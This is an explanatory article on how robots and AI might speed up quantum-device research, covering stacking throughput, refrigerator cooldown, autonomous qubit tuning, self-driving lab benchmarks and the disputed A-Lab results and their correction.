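Robots help more when a laboratory processes many samples together. Suppose that in the imaginary project, measuring takes 3 of the 8 later weeks, and a batch of any size can go through the other 5 weeks together. The table compares stacking by hand with stacking by a robot that is 100 times faster.

| Stacks in the batch | Gain if all are measured at once | Gain if they are measured one at a time |
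|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 2.9 times | 1.9 times |
| 20 | 10 times | 2.2 times |
| 100 | 34 times | 2.3 times |

Making 20 stacks takes 80 weeks by hand and 0.8 weeks by robot. If the later steps take 8 weeks in both cases, the totals are 88 and 8.8 weeks. The laboratory gets ten times as many results a year, but a researcher who wants only one device still waits about 8 weeks.

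If the refrigerator can handle only one device at a time, it soon limits the overall pace, and faster stacking can't raise the gain much above 2.3. MonArk's refrigerator has enough slow wires for 25 simple devices with four contacts each, but only enough for four devices like the Chinese robot's. Even with enough wires, the laboratory would need instruments that can measure several devices at once.

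### Days in the refrigerator

A conventional dilution refrigerator wired for qubits takes about 48 hours to cool, according to Geffroy, Nicolas and colleagues (2026) in *An ultracompact dilution refrigerator for fast quantum device characterization*. A bottom loader, which lets users insert a sample without warming the whole refrigerator, takes about 7 hours. The team, based mainly in Grenoble, built a 3-kilogram refrigerator that cools and warms back up in a total of 2.1 hours with its wiring installed.

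The small refrigerator cools only to 70 millikelvin. At that temperature, a 2.0-gigahertz qubit like MIT's would be in state 1 about 20% of the time, compared with about 1 time in 15,000 at 10 millikelvin. The Grenoble team's test qubits behaved as if their surroundings were at 177 millikelvin, and kept their energy for only about 2 microseconds. The team recommends the small refrigerator for screening many devices quickly, and conventional refrigerators for experiments that need long coherence.

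The speedup from faster cooling depends on how long the measurement that follows takes. With a six-day series, like the longest one in the Delaware experiments, the total would fall from 8 days to just over 6, making the process about 1.3 times as fast. With a one-hour check, it would fall from 49 hours to about 3, or about 16 times as fast. A laboratory with plenty of samples could instead cool 25 simple devices together in a conventional refrigerator, where the 48-hour cooldown would average less than 2 hours per device.

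#### Tuning a qubit overnight, or nearly

The closest published match to Luu's claim comes from the measuring stage. A new spin qubit can't be used until someone finds the right voltages for its gates, which usually takes experts weeks or even months, according to *Fully autonomous tuning of a spin qubit* (Schuff, Carballido and colleagues, 2024). The team, mainly from Oxford and Basel, wrote software that finds these voltages without human help and tested it on a germanium-silicon nanowire containing two quantum dots.

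The program works in four stages:

1. It finds gate voltages that form the two dots, using a neural network to recognize them in the measurements.
2. It adjusts the barriers around the dots with Bayesian optimization and avoids settings where stray charges disturb the signal.
3. It looks for a spin blockade, in which the spins' orientation stops the current. The qubit needs this effect for readout.
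4. It searches for the microwave pulse and magnetic field that make the qubit swing back and forth between its two states.

If a stage fails, the program returns to the next-best candidate from an earlier stage. It found a working qubit in 10 of 13 runs. The successful runs took 23 to 79 hours, and the median of 34 hours is about 10 times faster than two weeks and 43 times faster than two months. The comparison is rough because the team didn't time experts on the same device.

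Measurements took almost all of the 34 hours, so a faster decision program would barely help. Schuff and colleagues expected radio-frequency signals to make tuning much faster, because these signals can reveal changes in the dots more quickly than a small direct current can. *Automated All-RF Tuning for Spin Qubit Readout and Control* (2025) describes an automated routine of this kind for a germanium device. If AURORA could adapt such methods to dots in bilayer graphene, it might save more time than it could with a faster stacking robot.

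### Six times fewer experiments

AI can also save time by choosing experiments well, so that a laboratory needs fewer of them. Researchers measure this with an acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = experiments needed by the reference method / experiments needed with AI

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 63 comparisons from 42 studies. Not every study reported an acceleration factor, but the reported factors ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6.

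The median factor of 6 counts experiments, not how long each one takes, so it doesn't mean that a two-month project will take ten days. The factor also depends on the performance target. For one search for tougher 3D-printed structures, the survey lists 18 for one target and 56 for another.

The reference method matters even more. The most common one is random sampling, which few scientists would use to plan an expensive experiment. Of the 33 acceleration factors in the survey, 19 came from replaying old data, 7 from computer models and 7 from work the survey classes as experimental. The experimental factors have a median of 18, higher than the overall figure, but none came from comparing the software with an expert. The sample may also favour successes, because only about 40% of the 111 papers on self-driving laboratories found for the survey included a benchmark.

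The gains are smaller when software is compared with people, at least in short searches. In a simulated search for the best synthesis temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and software needed 10. In a test using data on a chemical reaction, 50 chemists achieved yields 15% higher than the software's over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth, the software was ahead on average, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

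AURORA may spend much of its time in the early phase, where people did better. Adesiji and colleagues report that the advantage over random sampling usually peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per variable. A search with five variables would need 50 to 100 experiments to reach that point. If each required six days of cold measurement, one refrigerator would need about 10 to 20 months. Their simulations also suggest that random variation between experiments greatly lengthens a search when small changes in the settings have large effects, as they do near the magic angle.

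The two kinds of saving multiply, however. If AI cuts the number of devices sixfold and robots make each project 1.5 times faster, the whole search goes 9 times faster. If AI improves on an expert's choices by only 1.3 times, the search goes about twice as fast.

### Seventeen days at Berkeley

A-Lab shows why a count of finished samples can be a poor measure of progress. It is an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an AURORA collaborator. Its robots mix powders, heat them and measure the products with X-rays. Software then checks whether the intended compound has formed and, if it hasn't, changes the recipe. In November 2023 a team led by Yan Zeng and Gerbrand Ceder reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

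Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, soon questioned the analysis on social media. He, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others then re-examined the results, along with two more compounds that A-Lab had made after people intervened. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the resulting paper, concluded that none of the 43 compounds was new.

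Their main argument concerns disorder, in which different elements share one set of positions at random, as sodium and potassium atoms can in a mixture of sodium chloride and potassium chloride. Disorder is hard to calculate, so prediction software usually gives each element its own positions. The result can look like a new, ordered compound when chemists already know the disordered version. Leeman and colleagues estimated that this was the case for two thirds of the claimed successes.

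Ordered and disordered versions of a compound can produce nearly the same X-ray pattern, because atoms with similar numbers of electrons scatter X-rays almost equally. The critics also found that A-Lab's software often fitted the patterns badly, and that known compounds, or mixtures of them, explained many of the patterns better. Three of the compounds were real, but other researchers had reported them by the time the A-Lab paper appeared. The critics argued that a laboratory must rule out known materials, as well as match the predicted one, before claiming a new material.

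In December 2023, Ceder replied to Palgrave's first comments with further data that he said confirmed A-Lab had made the compounds. He accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better, but said the team's aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University who was not involved, told Chemistry World (2024) that the approach deserved high-level publication. She added that, for now, a knowledgeable person had to work out what the robots had made.

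Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand for *Author Correction*, which *Nature* published in January 2026 after referees checked their work. The team confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the software's training data by mistake, leaving 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63%. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science.

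The corrected paper is good evidence that A-Lab can make many of its target compounds. It no longer supports the claim that A-Lab discovered dozens of materials in under three weeks, and it doesn't show how many of the 36 were new to science. Brown and colleagues' article, published a month after the correction, still repeats the original claim of 41 new compounds from 58 targets.

Later work has focused more on measured properties. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a version of A-Lab inside a glovebox, where robots and language-model agents helped researchers make 352 samples of air-sensitive lithium compounds and measure how well they conducted ions. A conductivity measurement is useful whether or not the compound is new. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review that accepts the corrected A-Lab figures, recommends that each study state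 whether it reports a design, a finished material, a measured property or a confirmed claim.

AURORA is less likely to mistake one compound for another, because its robots should have a record of which crystals went into each stack. But it could still misread a measurement. For example, a faulty contact can make a device's resistance appear to be zero, so Li and colleagues also checked how their superconductor responded to current and magnetic field. Without similar checks, AURORA's software could record a bad contact as a discovery and choose the next devices based on that mistake.

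### More samples or a better qubit?

A more consistent robot could nearly double the number of usable stacks without working any faster. If twist errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5°, about the error that atomic force microscopy showed in the Chinese robot's stacks, 31% of the stacks will fall within 0.2° of the magic angle, whether the laboratory makes 10 or 1,000. Halving the error would raise that share to 58%.

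A large supply of consistent devices still may not include a much better qubit. If many copies of one design had an average relaxation time of 50 microseconds and a standard deviation of 10, the best of 10 would typically reach about 65 microseconds, the best of 100 about 75, and the best of 1,000 about 82. The leading conventional transmons have relaxation times of more than 1,000 microseconds, and closing that gap will take a different material or design.

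Making more copies is most useful for detecting small improvements. With the same spread, researchers would need about 63 copies of each of two designs to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-microsecond difference, but only a handful of each for a 20-microsecond difference. Robots could therefore help researchers improve a design through many small steps, each too small to detect with two or three handmade devices.

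Other laboratories have already found better materials by working faster. Brown and colleagues describe a mobile robot that ran 688 experiments in eight days and found light-driven catalysts six times as active as the first ones it tried. They expect more discoveries as research groups finish building their machines and start using them. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) attributes the limited impact of early self-driving laboratories to narrow tasks, equipment that doesn't work well together and reliance on rules written by people.

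### Stacks too tall to make by hand

Robots may matter most for stacks that people can't realistically make. A person who succeeds with 90% of layers would complete an 80-layer stack about once in 4,600 attempts. A robot that succeeds with 99% of layers would complete one in about 45% of attempts. The Chicago robot has built stacks that tall, and at its top speed it would take less than three hours to build one.

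Such stacks have already produced new physics. According to Davari and colleagues, the Chicago team used its robot to stack up to 17 layers of molybdenum disulfide, turning each layer a little further than the one before. The stack's light absorption changed with the number of layers in an unexpected pattern. Davari and colleagues predict that the most interesting stacks will soon be too complex to make by hand. They also write that researchers often consider it too difficult, risky or slow to repeat other groups' major results by hand, so robots could help check past discoveries as well as make new ones.

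The gains could also be much larger if AURORA speeds up every stage. If stacking took 7 hours, patterning 3 days, cooling 2 days, measuring 34 hours and analysis half a day, the imaginary 12-week project would take about a week, nearly 12 times faster. The patterning and analysis times are guesses, but the cooling time is typical of existing refrigerators, and the measuring time matches the median for the spin-qubit software.

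At that rate, searching through 18 devices one after another would take about 18 weeks instead of more than four years. If AI also cut the number of devices sixfold, to three, the search would take about three weeks.
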